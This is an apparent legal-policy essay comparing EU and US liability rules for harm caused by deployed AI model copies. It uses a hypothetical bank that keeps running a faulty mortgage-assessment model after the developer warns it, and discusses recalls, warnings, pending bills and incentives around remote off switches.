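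Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers the provider's duties to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose. A bank that turned a general-purpose model into a tool for assessing mortgage applicants would become the provider of that tool and would have to correct or recall it. The original developer would have to give the bank information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

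Taking over responsibility for the underlying model is harder. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes responsible only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and few customers would use close to that much.

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. Other high-risk systems have until 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank that installs a model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change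 its design may never come under these rules.

### Warnings, recalls and missing guards in the US

American product liability is mostly state law, but courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary published by the American Law Institute in 1998. It recognises a duty to warn about a danger that the seller discovers, or should have discovered, after the sale. The duty applies only if the danger is substantial enough to justify the burden of a warning and the seller can identify and reach people who probably don't know about it. A developer could easily warn a bank on its customer list. It couldn't contact everyone holding a leaked copy, though it could publish a notice.

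Sellers rarely have to do more than warn their customers. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the law or a government order specifically required a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A developer that warned its customers properly would usually have met its duties after the sale, but it could still be liable for the original fault.

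A developer may have a defence if the customer misused or modified the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't responsible for the factory's changes to a machine that was safe when sold. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder from which someone had removed the guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about a modification it can foresee. Developers know that customers can fine-tune a model to refuse less often, so they might need to warn about the dangers.

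Courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's suicide proceed against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. A developer that only delivered a file could argue that it had played no such part. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

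Contracts can shift the cost of liability between businesses. If a bank runs a model after losing its licence to use it, for example, the contract might require the bank to indemnify the developer, which means covering whatever the developer has to pay. Anyone harmed could still sue the developer, and the indemnity would be worth little if the bank went bankrupt.

### What Congress might change

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability would depend on who developed the model, and they mention no exception for copies the developer can't reach. The word "unintended" could also be hard to apply if, for example, a bank deliberately used a model to mislead borrowers and the developer hadn't intended that use.

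In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so victims could presumably keep using state product liability law. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability framework under which customers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or dangerously misused it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil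 and criminal liability for both makers and users.

The RISE Act, by contrast, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Doctors and lawyers who used those models would remain liable to their patients and clients, VentureBeat reports. California's SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to a California State Senate press release.

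### A bank that ignores the warning

Suppose that in January 2028 a bank installs a general-purpose model on its own servers and uses it to assess mortgage applications. In March, the developer discovers that the model sometimes attributes one person's debts to another person with a similar name. The developer revokes the licence and explains the fault, but the bank keeps using the model. In May, the bank wrongly rejects a woman's application, and she loses a €30,000 deposit on a house.

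She couldn't recover the deposit from the developer under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which excludes purely financial losses. If the rejection had caused a medically recognised depression, she could claim for her treatment and lost income, but still not for the deposit. The warning wouldn't protect the developer from a claim for the depression.

Her best claim for the deposit is against the bank, under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR requires the bank to keep the personal data it uses accurate, and people can claim compensation for financial losses if it breaks the rules. The bank is responsible, rather than a developer that never sees her data, because the bank decides how to use it. After the warning, the bank could hardly argue that the mistake wasn't its fault.

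She would still need to find out what went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. The explanation could reveal that the bank's model had confused her with someone else.

She might also sue the bank for negligence in a national court. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made that easier by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, but that centre-right members want less regulation.

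In the US, she would be in a weaker position. American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so she would probably get nothing from the developer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the bank's specific reasons for rejecting her, but it mainly prohibits discrimination and doesn't compensate people for every mistake. She could sue the bank for negligence, but courts are often reluctant to find that a lender owes applicants a duty of care. The SAFE AI Act might not help, because the model only gave the bank a wrong assessment, which is less clearly an action against a third party than sending her money to the wrong account would be.

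### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows who would be the most promising party for the applicant to sue over her deposit in each version of the case.

| What changes | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The bank | The bank, but with difficulty |
| The developer gives no warning | The bank | Possibly nobody |
| The bank has fine-tuned its copy | The bank | The bank, but with difficulty |
| Another lender runs a stolen copy | That lender | That lender, but with difficulty |
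| A government agency runs the copy | The agency | The agency, if the law lets her sue it |

If the developer had revoked the licence without mentioning the fault, the bank would have known that it was breaking its contract, but not that its assessments were unreliable. A court probably wouldn't treat unlicensed use as negligence towards the applicant, because the licence protects the developer's business, not mortgage applicants. In the EU, the bank would still be responsible for inaccurate data. If it had to pay compensation, it could try to recover the money from the developer, subject to any liability limit in the contract.

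The developer might owe her nothing in either system, even if it had known about the fault for months. This is a serious gap, since the developer may be the only one who knows about the fault. If the fault had injured someone, an American court could hold the developer liable for not disclosing it.

If the bank had fine-tuned its copy, the cause of the fault would become important, especially in an injury case. Under the EU directive, a company that modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't affected. Fine-tuning often changes weights throughout the model, so there may be no such part. The bank would have a stronger defense if it had trained only a separate adapter and left the original weights unchanged. Either side could test the original model on the same applications. If the original made the same mistake, the bank's changes probably didn't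 cause it.

Now suppose a bank employee copied the weights and sold them to an online lender, which rejected the applicant. She could sue the lender if she could find it and it had money to pay damages. In an injury case in the EU, the developer could argue that it never placed the stolen copy on the market. That defence would be strong if the thief had taken an unreleased model from the developer's own servers, but weaker if the developer was already selling the model.

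American courts often hold that an owner is not responsible for harm done with stolen property, unless the theft and the harm were foreseeable. Some have held drivers liable for leaving their keys in a car that a thief then crashed. A developer that protected its weights badly might face a similar argument.

The holder could also be a government agency, such as the US Department of Agriculture, which lends directly to some rural home buyers. The applicant could sue the federal government for negligence only where Congress allows it, and the law excludes claims over many policy decisions and false statements by officials. The developer couldn't count on an indemnity either, because federal agencies generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses. In the EU, the GDPR also applies to most public bodies.

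Developers that supply the US military may have an extra defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine co-pilot survived a helicopter crash at sea but drowned, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment followed them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

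This defence fits equipment built to order better than a standard AI model. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and so hasn't chosen the design of the hatch. An agency that buys a general-purpose model hasn't specified the model's behaviour either. Claude Gov is a closer case because the Pentagon tests and approves each version, but testing a finished model isn't the same as specifying its design. The warning condition gives developers a good reason to report flaws to the military quickly.

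### Should the maker or the holder pay?

The best argument for making the developer pay for harm its copies cause is that the developer makes the important choices before anyone else has a copy. It decides how well to test the model, which customers to trust, and whether to encrypt the weights or require an expiring licence. Having to pay would give it a reason to take more care over all of these.

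Some people want strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule that a tiger's owner is liable for anyone it hurts. That rule applies to the person keeping the tiger and wouldn't normally cover a breeder who sold it years earlier, so the comparison supports liability for the bank holding the copy at least as well as for the developer.

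Developers could object that it is unfair to make them pay for harm caused by a copy they can't stop, particularly after they have told the holder to stop using it. Liability might also end on-premises sales, because a developer that faced unlimited claims could insist on hosting every model itself, which would exclude customers that aren't allowed to send their data elsewhere. The developer might even stop selling to banks and offer credit assessments directly. Kahn lists this kind of move into customers' business as a possible drawback of strict liability.

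Carmakers can't stop the cars they have sold, yet they still sell cars. They are liable for defects but not for every bad driver, and they can cover that liability by buying insurance and raising prices. The same approach could work for most AI models. The objection to holding developers liable for copies they can't reach is stronger if they must pay for any unintended action by the model, even without a defect, or if the possible damage is too large to insure.

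Making the holder liable puts the duty on the party that can act. The bank could turn off its copy in minutes, and after March it knew the reason to do so. But a holder can't be expected to act on a fault nobody has told it about, and it may not have enough money to compensate its victims. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which shows that a claim against the company running a system may be worth little.

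These arguments favour dividing responsibility. The developer should pay for faults in what it delivered and for failing to warn about them, while a holder that ignores a clear warning should bear most of the cost of continuing. Victims shouldn't have to work out the shares. The EU directive lets them claim the full amount from any of the companies it makes liable, and leaves those companies to settle up afterwards. Lawmakers could extend this to holders that keep using a model they know is faulty, and to financial losses. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the European Parliament, discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

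### Escaping liability by giving up control

If the law makes developers liable only for copies they control, they have a reason to give up control. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance each year of causing €50 million in damage, and a remote switch would reduce that to 0.4%. A developer that was liable either way would save an average of €300,000 a year by having the switch. But if it was liable only when it had a switch, it would pay an average of €200,000 a year in damages with one and nothing without one.

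The EU directive creates a weaker version of this problem. A developer that can't supply updates isn't liable for failing to supply them. It also isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at delivery or, if it kept control of the copy, at any time during that control. If a copy was delivered in January 2028 with a flaw that nobody could detect until 2029, a developer that kept its update channel could be liable for harm in 2030, while one that gave up the channel at delivery might not be. EU countries can remove this defence for some types of product, but elsewhere it slightly favours developers that give up control.

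Giving up control doesn't excuse a developer for faults it could have found before delivery. The lack of an off switch could itself count as a design defect. In many US states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An injured person could argue that the developer should have used an expiring licence, which developers can already build.

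The developer's best defence would be that the customer had refused an off switch. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in a parking yard after the coach company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer knew about the alarm, the bus was reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer was in a better position to judge whether it needed one. A developer could make a similar argument about a bank's copy only if it had offered the bank an expiring licence, and it would still have to show that the model was reasonably safe without one.
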